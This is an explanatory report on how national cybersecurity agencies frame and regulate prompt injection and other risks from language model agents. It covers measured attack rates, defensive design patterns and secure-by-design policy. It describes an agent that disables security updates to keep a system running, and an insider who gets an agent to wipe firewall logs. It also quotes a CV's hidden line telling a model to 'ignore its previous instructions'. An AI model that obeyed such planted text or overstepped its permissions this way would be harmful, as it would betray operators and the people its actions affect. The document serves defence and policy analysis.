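# How national cybersecurity agencies frame and regulate risks from language model agents

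## Language model agents and the agencies that issue guidance on them

A language model agent ("agent" below) is a computer system in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, data sources and memory. The model is a program that its developer has trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Companies and governments use agents to sort email, write software, answer customers and approve purchases. National cybersecurity agencies, the public bodies that help a country defend its computer networks, were already publishing advice on the security of language models in 2023, and by 2026 much of that advice concerned agents. A blog post by one technical director and a regulation backed by fines can deal with the same weakness, so anyone who has to act on these documents needs to know the status of each.

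### What an agent is

Six agencies from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed on one description of an agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the document's release on 1 May 2026. The agencies describe an agent as a language model combined with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. One of their examples is an agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors. Its tools are the interfaces it uses to send emails and release payments, and its data sources include the contract files. Memory carries over information from earlier steps, and the planning workflow breaks a goal into smaller tasks.

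These parts work in a loop. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, the goal, a list of available tools and any relevant memory. (The operator is the organisation that uses the agent; the developer builds the model or the agent.) The model produces text, some of which names a tool and the values to pass to it. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the output marks the task as finished or some limit stops the loop. Everything the tools return, such as the body of an email, therefore ends up in the same run of text as the operator's instructions.

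A simple chatbot uses the same kind of model without most of this machinery. It returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. The Five Eyes agencies distinguish generative AI, which makes content for people to use, from agents, which can plan and act without human intervention. Agents also pursue goals that their users have only loosely specified, start work when a preset condition occurs, and sometimes create sub-agents for parts of a job. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about an invoice, a clerk can ignore it, but an agent with payment rights may pay the invoice before anyone can catch the mistake.

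Other official definitions are similar. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, describes agents as systems that create content and also carry out complex tasks autonomously. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines them as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a goal, typically with at least one generative model plus scaffolding. None of these definitions specifies how much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent, so a chatbot that can search the web might or might not qualify.

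That last document, from October 2026, uses the term "SI agents", short for "super intelligence" agents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with the new label. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In US federal documents since that autumn, the term has covered AI of any kind, including simple email assistants, although outside the government it typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

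Agencies still use both the old and new terms. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) went online nine years before the order and now has the new title. The GAO, which answers to Congress, kept "AI" in its November report. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some federal agencies were still using the old term too. The May guidance on "agentic AI" and the October practices on "SI agents" therefore concern the same kind of system, although the October practices were written with the most capable models in mind.

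### Attacks, misbehaviour and misuse

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model treats text supplied to it as an instruction that its operator never gave. In the direct form, the attacker personally enters the text into the system. The Five Eyes agencies describe such a case, though they classify it under "behaviour risks". A malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access across the file system, even though the insider is not in the group with authority over those logs.

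In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the system will read, such as an email or a web page, and needs no access to the system itself. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK), illustrates this with a job application in the agency's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software sends a model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the text of the CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A person looking at the page sees nothing odd, but the model receives the hidden sentence with the rest of the text. If the model's output follows that sentence, the candidate has influenced the recruiter's system without logging in to it.

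The CV is an example of untrusted content, which is any text that reaches the model from a party whose instructions the operator does not intend it to follow. Agents take in a lot of untrusted content. The Five Eyes agencies mention phishing emails that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware, web searches that bring hostile text into the prompt, and outside tools that send instructions back to the model. The damage depends on what the agent can do. A CV scorer with no tools can do little more than return a wrong score. When a model's output drives tools, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. David C also argues that it may never be possible to remove the weakness fully. That would leave a residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place and that someone must accept or refuse.

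Agents can also do harm without an attacker. In another Five Eyes example, an operator tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they cause reboots. US agencies use the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed, excluding those caused by a prompt injection. Investigators may find this distinction harder to make, because a prompt injection and a badly specified goal can both lead an agent to delete a log, and in either case the audit trail shows a trusted agent using its own permissions. Practical advice tends to cover both. NCSC-UK's recommendations of May 2026 include incident plans that cover failures, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

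The subject here is attacks on agents and misbehaviour by agents. Intruders also use agents to carry out attacks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert of 30 November 2026, covers that use, as do related notices from the FBI, Canada and the UK.

### The agencies and their powers

Most of the agencies that issue guidance on language model agents can only advise. The others can usually compel government departments or operators of essential services, but seldom the companies that build language models.

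NCSC-UK is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It publishes guidance and helps victims of attacks, but it cannot fine anyone; separate regulators enforce the UK's network security regulations in each sector. Its advice on agents is still provisional. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that formal guidance is due to replace the agency's interim recommendations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) are also part of signals intelligence agencies and mainly advise. Unusually, Australian ministers can authorise the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), under the country's critical infrastructure law, to intervene in a company's systems as a last resort in a serious incident.

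In the United States, three bodies do this work. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must obey. It has no such authority over private companies. Its November alert refers all organisations to Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on prioritising security updates, as a useful framework, but only federal civilian agencies are required to follow it. CISA's standing in AI policy is also unsettled. When the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 to coordinate federal dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it.

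The National Security Agency (NSA) can also issue binding directives, but for national security systems, chiefly military and intelligence networks. Its Super Intelligence Security Center handles AI. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury joint tasks on the release of frontier models, the most capable ones. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA is to assess new models against a secret benchmark, within a framework that developers join voluntarily.

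The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes standards and test methods. It is not a regulator, although federal law makes some of its standards compulsory for federal agencies. Its AI centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. NIST typically issues a draft, collects comments and revises it. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for instance, was open for comment as a draft from 24 November to 22 February.

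Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned of indirect prompt injection in applications with built-in language models in July 2023, more than two years before the NCSC-UK post. The BSI also has more power than its British counterpart. Since December 2025, when Germany's law implementing the EU's NIS2 directive on network security took effect, it has supervised tens of thousands of companies and can order them to fix problems or fine them. The French agency ANSSI, which reports to the prime minister's office, helps set security rules for operators of vital services and can audit them. In August 2025 the two agencies jointly published design principles for systems based on language models, with agents among their main concerns. The EU's agency, ENISA, advises member states, prepares certification schemes and runs shared services, while national authorities and the European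 Commission handle enforcement.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) both advises and regulates. Its head can give binding directions to the owners of critical information infrastructure, but its October 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems are voluntary. So is a draft addendum on agents that it released for comment a year later. China splits these functions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes binding rules for telecoms and software companies and was one of seven bodies that issued the country's 2023 measures on generative AI services. CNCERT, the national emergency response team, coordinates technical work and issues warnings but does not impose penalties. Its warnings include a March 2026 notice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

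### From advice to law

An official text on agents can have one of four degrees of force. Advice is the weakest, because an organisation may ignore it without breaking any rule. A voluntary standard has no more legal force by itself, but its requirements are precise enough for an auditor to check a system against them. A contract condition binds whoever signs the contract, and a buyer can refuse payment or end the deal if the supplier falls short. Law binds everyone within its scope, and regulators or courts enforce it.

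The wording of agency guidance is a poor indicator of whether it is binding. The Five Eyes agencies' statement that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" is advice, although it sounds like a prohibition. NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[s]" all organisations that use such systems to adopt the October practices, but describes the practices as voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) also describes them as voluntary, and describes the NSA document as the federal government's most detailed guidance yet on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

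Guidance can also gain force after publication. US defence contracts require suppliers that hold certain sensitive information to follow a NIST publication, so a document from a body with no regulatory power binds thousands of companies. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Even non-binding advice can matter later, because it makes it harder for organisations to claim they didn't know about a risk. Security consultant John Strand said of the November alerts that organisations that have received a warning "may have to answer for what they did in response" (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

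The table lists the main documents by date. Two of the laws are EU regulations. The AI Act sets duties according to a system's risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The European standards body ETSI issued the technical specification, and David C's recommendations follow the specification's structure.

| Date | Issuer | Document | Audience | Force |
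|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | BSI | Warning on indirect prompt injection | Organisations building models into applications | Advice |
| July 2023 | MIIT and six other Chinese bodies | Interim measures on generative AI services | Providers serving the public in China | Law |
| Nov 2023 | NCSC-UK, CISA and partners, including BSI, ANSSI and CSA | Guidelines for secure AI system development | Providers of AI systems | Advice |
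| April 2024 | NSA and Five Eyes partners | Deploying AI Systems Securely | Organisations running AI that others built | Advice |
| June 2024 | EU | AI Act | Developers and operators | Law |
| Oct 2024 | CSA | Guidelines on securing AI systems | System owners | Advice |
| Oct 2024 | EU | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of digital products | Law |
| April 2025 | ETSI | TS 104 223, baseline security requirements for AI | Developers and operators | Voluntary standard |
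| Aug 2025 | BSI and ANSSI | Design principles for language model systems | Developers and operators | Advice |
| Dec 2025 | NCSC-UK (David C) | Blog post on prompt injection | Security professionals | Advice |
| March 2026 | CNCERT | Notice on OpenClaw | Users and operators | Advice |
| May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate and Five Eyes partners | Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Advice |
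| Aug 2026 | NCSC-UK | Interim advice on agentic AI | Organisations adopting agents | Advice |
| Oct 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Key practices for SI incidents | Organisations training or testing advanced agents | Advice |

The three laws in the table date from 2023 and 2024 and address AI or software in general. The documents that specifically address agents are advisory, so how far the older laws apply to an agent that follows hidden instructions from a third party is largely a matter of interpretation.

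## Whether prompt injection can be fixed

How regulators and courts interpret those laws will depend partly on whether it was technically possible for the developer or operator to stop the agent from following the hidden instructions. In the NCSC-UK post of 8 December 2025, David C argues that there is reason to doubt it. He starts by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw that programmers learned to fix.

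### The NCSC-UK argument

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up customers by surname, and a careless programmer builds the command by pasting in whatever the user types. If the typed text contains SQL, the database executes that too, and may return or delete the whole customer table.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`, and the database interprets the command without reference to any user's text. The program sends the typed text separately, as the placeholder's value. The database compares that value with the stored surnames and never interprets it as a command, whatever characters it contains. David C describes a similar remedy in hardware, a feature of ARM processors that tags each area of memory with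 its purpose and enforces the separation.

Language models have no equivalent of the placeholder. The recruiter's instruction to score a CV and the CV itself reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model processes both the same way, by computing which token is likely to come next.

Researchers have tried other ways to separate instructions from data. They train models to prioritise the operator's instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, mark the data with tags, and run filters to detect attacks. David C accepts that marking can make an attack harder, but is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. All these methods make a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, whereas a parameterised query makes it impossible for a database to run injected data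 as a command.

David C concludes that it is "very possible" that no defence will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. The post's summary calls this "a good chance", but other passages are firmer, stating that the risk "can't be mitigated" and that no product or appliance will remove it fully. The argument supports only the hedged version, because it rests on how current models work, and future models may work differently. A database that receives a carelessly built command also gets instructions and data in one stream of text, and parameterised queries fixed this by passing the data separately. Whether prompt injection can be fixed therefore depends largely on whether anyone can build a similar separation into a language model.

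David C suggests comparing prompt injection to the confused deputy problem instead of SQL injection. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners give an example in their May 2026 guidance, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker had no right to do directly. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix this flaw, for example by making the program check on whose behalf each request comes. A language model can judge this only from the text, which may be false, so David C calls such models "inherently confusable". The Five Eyes agencies put more emphasis on the system around the model. They blame the damage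 in their example on excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls, all of which an organisation can change without changing the model.

David C's advice is much the same in practice. Designers should rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the language model outputs. The system's owner should then treat what is left as a residual risk. If the system cannot tolerate that risk, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

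The history of SQL injection suggests that even a complete fix for prompt injection would take a long time to spread. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and they became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. For much of that time programmers could write parameterised queries, but many didn't. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

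### How other agencies describe the flaw

BSI called indirect prompt injection an "intrinsic vulnerability" in the title of its July 2023 warning. According to it-sa 365 (2023), the online platform of a German security trade fair, the agency wrote that such attacks are "fundamentally difficult to prevent" and that it "currently" knew of no reliable countermeasure that did not also significantly limit what the system could do.

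The warning drew on work by researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, who had reported the flaws to OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. CISPA said at the time that the companies could not yet fix the flaws fully because of their complexity. BSI asked companies that build language models into their applications to explicitly cover indirect prompt injection in a risk analysis. According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, BSI's later guidance on this type of attack is expected to make attacks harder and reduce the harm they do, but does not guarantee immunity.

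In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) attributes prompt injection to the same cause as David C does, which is that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels". NIST draws a milder conclusion. Current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques", so designers may want to assume that an attack is possible whenever a model reads untrusted content. In its chapter on open challenges, NIST also reports theoretical results which imply that fully robust machine learning systems may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions. This claim is stronger than David C's, but it concerns machine learning in general, and NIST offers it as a reason for caution in high-stakes uses.

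The Five Eyes agencies deal with the matter under the heading "Inherited risks of LLMs". An agent has a language model at its core, they reason, so it inherits the model's vulnerabilities, including prompt injection. That passage gives no view on whether the inheritance is permanent, although NCSC-UK co-wrote the document and had published David C's post less than five months earlier. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the French agency's summary of its joint paper with BSI, concentrates on countermeasures such as restricted access rights and human supervision of critical decisions. ("Zero trust" means that a system checks every request and trusts no component by default.)

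None of these statements contains the word "unfixable". David C and BSI come closest to saying that prompt injection can't be fixed, but both allow that this could change.

### Four meanings of "unfixable"

People who call prompt injection unfixable may mean that no change to the model can remove the flaw, that nobody can build a safe system around a flawed model, that a fix would leave agents too limited to be useful, or that nobody has found a fix so far. An operator would respond differently to each claim. Operators who believe that no safe system is possible should keep agents away from anything valuable, but those who think only that the model can't be fixed can put safeguards outside it.

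### Removing the flaw from the model

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that training can remove the flaw. NIST cites a finding that, as long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rare but not impossible therefore leaves the model open to attack. The finding does not provide a way to discover that prompt, though, and in an indirect attack the attacker writes only part of the prompt. NIST still recommends adversarial testing because it may make a successful attack take more effort than most attackers can manage.

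The record of published defences is poor. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Training on more examples can leave agents easier to hijack, according to research described in Zorz (2026), *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. The same research found that a large number of successful attacks could turn out to be one attack repeated. NIST warns that a second model added as a detector is itself open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

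Even so, developers have made models considerably harder to attack. They publish measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat covered the injection figures in Anthropic's card of February 2026. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported the results, including a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Cross (2026) gives the October figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The academic benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) tests DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a Chinese model, using software that adapts its attacks to the defence in place.

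| Reported by | System | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Anthropic model operating a graphical interface | One attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | Same | Up to 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | Same | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
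| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Cross | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |
| AutoDojo | DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a filter | Adapted attacks | 8.2% |

The rows come from different tests, so a lower figure in one does not make that model safer than a model in another. The two successive Anthropic models can be compared because both took the Gray Swan test, where the figure fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also warns that the newer model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The source of the text still matters a great deal in OpenAI's figures, where GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in the direct test but only 97.13% in the indirect one.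 Most of what an agent reads reaches it indirectly.

The most striking result in the table is that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. Browsing is a hard case because every page, embedded document and advertisement may carry instructions, as Anthropic points out, and the agent can fill in forms and download files. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (reposted in Willison, 2026). But the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers also don't choose their attacks at random, and NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, money or luck can do.

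Independent testers still succeed with prompt injection attacks. In November 2026 PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in finding problems, just as Anthropic has an interest in reporting progress. Agents are also much easier to hijack when users leave more to their discretion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded in 66.7% of the banking tasks that left the most to the agent's discretion and in 13.9% of those that the user had specified fully.

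Few of these attacks have led to known harm so far, but the industry body OWASP kept prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language model applications in August 2026 (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The small number of incidents may mean that the defences work, or that attackers have not yet had much reason to try.

On this evidence, nobody has removed the flaw from the models now in use. Developers have reduced it, in some settings to a level that tests of ordinary size cannot detect.

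### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described an earlier success rate of 1% against Anthropic's defences as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The reason is that an attacker can often try again at almost no cost. Suppose each malicious email has a 0.5% chance of hijacking an agent and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single email fails is 0.995, and the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.7%. The probability of at least one success is therefore

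1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. It passes one half at the 139th email.

Real attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's February figures, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 79% chance of success within eight attempts, but the measured rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th. A plausible explanation is that scenarios differ, with attacks succeeding almost at once in some and almost never in others. Repeating the same kind of attack, as in the research that Zorz describes, would also add little to the attacker's chance of success.

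Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attack always works against one agent in 200 and never against the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one agent and sends it 1,000 emails also has only a 0.5% chance of success, because if the first email fails, the rest will too. With the same average, that chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.3%, depending on how the weakness is spread. An operator cannot tell which is closer from a system card that reports only a single-attempt rate.

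The formula also leaves out learning by attackers and defenders. An attacker who studies each failure may do better on the next attempt, so the risk can grow faster than it would if attempts were independent. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that failed tool calls in the logs may reveal those attacks to defenders early.

A national agency has to consider many organisations at once. If an attacker sends one prompt injection email to each of 1,000 agents and the average chance of success is 0.5%, the expected number of successes is five, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the organisations use the same model, the successes may be clustered, so that one email fails against almost every agent and a slightly different one works against hundreds on the same day.

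### Building a safe system around the model

A system can be safe in important respects even if the model inside it is easy to fool. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build such systems. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they ask what more limited agents can do safely. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

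The action selector is the strictest of the designs. The model translates a customer's request into one of a few fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the latest order. It never receives what the action returns, so text in the results cannot influence it.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any of their results. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the text of the email, so the boss may receive a false schedule.

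The map-reduce design suits large numbers of documents. A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns an answer in a narrow format, such as a number, which ordinary software can check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list screening job applications as one use. A hidden sentence in one CV could raise that candidate's score but could not affect other candidates' scores or make the system send an email. The recruiter would still interview the wrong person, so the design limits the damage but does not prevent the manipulation.

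The dual LLM design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts, say, an address from an email, ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model handles only the label, and the software substitutes the address when it calls the tool. The label is similar to a placeholder in a parameterised query, because the privileged model never interprets the value it stands for.

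CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, takes this idea furthest. The model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and ordinary software runs it. In the calendar example, the program's three lines read today's entries, have a model without tools format them, and send the result to the boss's address. Because the model writes the program before any entries are read, nothing in them can add a tool call or redirect the email. This holds even if the attacker fully controls the model that formats the entries. As with plan-then-execute, the entries can still affect the wording of the email.

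The guarantee is also weaker when the program has to take an important value from untrusted content. If the user asks the agent to reply to whatever address appears in a document, an attacker who controls the document can choose where the reply goes. Designers can deal with some of these cases by recording where each value came from and having ordinary software refuse certain combinations, such as sending a confidential file to an address from an unknown web page. CaMeL makes such data flows explicit. Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information, and PYMNTS describes it as a way to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically.

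The remaining design, context minimisation, addresses direct attacks. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes the reply.

These designs show that a safe system is possible, if "safe" means that particular actions cannot happen. None of them ensures that an agent's answers are true. David C's post recommends both the CaMeL paper and the work of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, so the NCSC-UK argument is best read as a claim about the model.

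### The cost in usefulness

BSI warned in 2023 that the only reliable countermeasures to prompt injection reduced functionality. The evidence since then mostly supports this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 published defences and found that 34 cannot handle tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads along the way, because they treat the user's original request as the only source of authority. If the user writes "do the things on the list that Maria sent", such a defence blocks the items on the list because the user did not name them. The survey also found that 33 of the 41 defences need additional computation.

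Filters can also make an agent less useful. *AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed set of attacks that had succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter never succeeded with it. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of about two-fifths. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more than the fixed attacks had achieved with no filter.

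How much usefulness an agent loses under a sound design depends on its job. A customer service agent with a dozen fixed actions loses little under the action selector design. A programming agent is much harder to constrain because it uses the error messages and documentation it reads to decide what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match only one of the six designs, the dual LLM, to their software engineering case. The claim that a fix sacrifices too much usefulness therefore holds for the open-ended agents that companies most want to sell, but is wrong for many narrower ones.

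### Whether new architectures could restore the boundary

The models discussed so far process instructions and data in the same way. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes, but some researchers are trying to build models that treat instructions and data differently. A standard model represents each token with a single embedding, which is a list of numbers. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model in which the embedding also depends on whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data, so the distinction is present from the first step of the computation. To isolate the effect of the new architecture, the researchers trained their models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with accompanying data, and on no attacks.

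*Heads of Security* (2026) describes a change to a different part of the model: attention, the mechanism through which one part of a text influences how the model processes another. The researchers added learned gates to attention to improve resistance to injection, and tested two open models on several benchmarks. One benchmark, AgentDojo, plants hostile tasks in the tool outputs of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel agents, then uses ordinary software to check whether the agent carried them out.

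This work answers part of David C's argument, since a language model no longer has to receive data and instructions in an identical form. But a parameterised query works because the database's own code never treats the value as a command. In these models, the label is just another input, and the model has to learn from training what to do with it. If a model nearly always handled the label correctly, attacks would succeed even less often, but programmers would still lack the kind of guarantee they have with SQL. Whether another architecture could provide that guarantee is an open question, so the most anyone can establish about models in general is that there is no fix yet.

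Prompt injection also poses a difficulty that better engineering of the model would not remove. The shop's programmer knows in advance that a surname is never a command. But someone who asks an agent to work through a colleague's list wants it to follow the instructions in that document, though not any that a stranger has slipped into the same file. The model receives both as data. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote each line and what the user has authorised that person to request, and the text does not reliably contain either fact.

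## Secure by design when one component cannot be made secure

Nobody has yet eliminated prompt injection from language models, so every agent that reads untrusted content ships with a known flaw in its central component. Many of the cybersecurity agencies that describe this flaw have also told software makers, since 2023, to stop shipping products with well-known kinds of flaws. Whether agent developers can follow that advice depends on what the agencies mean by a secure product.

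### What the agencies asked for in 2023

Secure by design is the principle that makers should build security into a product from the start and not leave it to customers. Its standard statement is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which ten agencies from seven countries, including CISA, NCSC-UK and BSI, published on 13 April 2023. The agencies call a product secure by design if its maker has built it to protect reasonably against attackers who try to get into devices, data and connected infrastructure. A companion principle, secure by default, means that the protections work as soon as the customer installs the product, at no extra cost.

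Eight more agencies joined an October 2023 update, which The Title Report covered. The update expands on three principles: makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be radically transparent and accountable, and have their leaders back security. All of this is advice, but it is strongly worded. In the original announcement, carried by the US defence information centre CSIAC, the agencies urge makers to "permit only secure-by-design and -default products to be shipped to customers".

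The agencies also want makers to remove whole classes of vulnerability, which are groups of flaws with the same root cause. If a maker only repairs these flaws one at a time, its programmers can keep creating new ones, so it is better to change their tools to make the mistake impossible or at least difficult. NCSC-UK gives the example of Microsoft, which banned `strcpy` and related functions. `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits the space available. The agency credits the ban with a 41% reduction in vulnerabilities between Windows XP and its successor, Vista.

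SQL injection is the model case for secure by design. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection flaws to steal data through a file transfer product made by Progress. The thefts affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). Progress had to patch three critical vulnerabilities in about two weeks. In March 2024 CISA and the FBI responded with CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*. They complained that makers were still shipping the defect two decades after it became widely known, despite effective remedies, and told developers to use parameterised queries.

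The alert is persuasive because the fix took little effort and was already available, but it offers no guidance on a class of flaw that cannot be fixed. A voluntary pledge that CISA organised two months later is easier to apply to agents. Security Magazine (2024) reported that 68 software manufacturers signed it, committing to seven goals, including a measurable reduction in one or more classes of vulnerability within a year. A developer whose newer model resists more injections than its predecessor could arguably claim to have met that goal, even though no developer could claim to have eliminated that class of vulnerability.

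### Forgivable and unforgivable flaws

NCSC-UK's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, published on 28 January 2025, sets out how to decide which flaws a software maker has no excuse for. It takes the word "unforgivable" from a 2007 paper by Steve Christey of MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Christey listed 13 flaws that should never appear in carefully made software, and most of them still exist in some form.

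The method starts from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses of 2023. NCSC-UK identified 11 mitigations for them and scored each from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard) on cost, how widely developers understand it, and technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 makes a mitigation easy, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 to 9 hard. A flaw is unforgivable if an easy mitigation would have dealt with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Eradicate “Unforgivable” Vulnerabilities* explains that the remedy for such a flaw is cheap and fully documented and doesn't have too many prerequisites. In Assured's (2025) paraphrase, a forgivable flaw is subtle and little documented, and its fix is expensive and has complex prerequisites.

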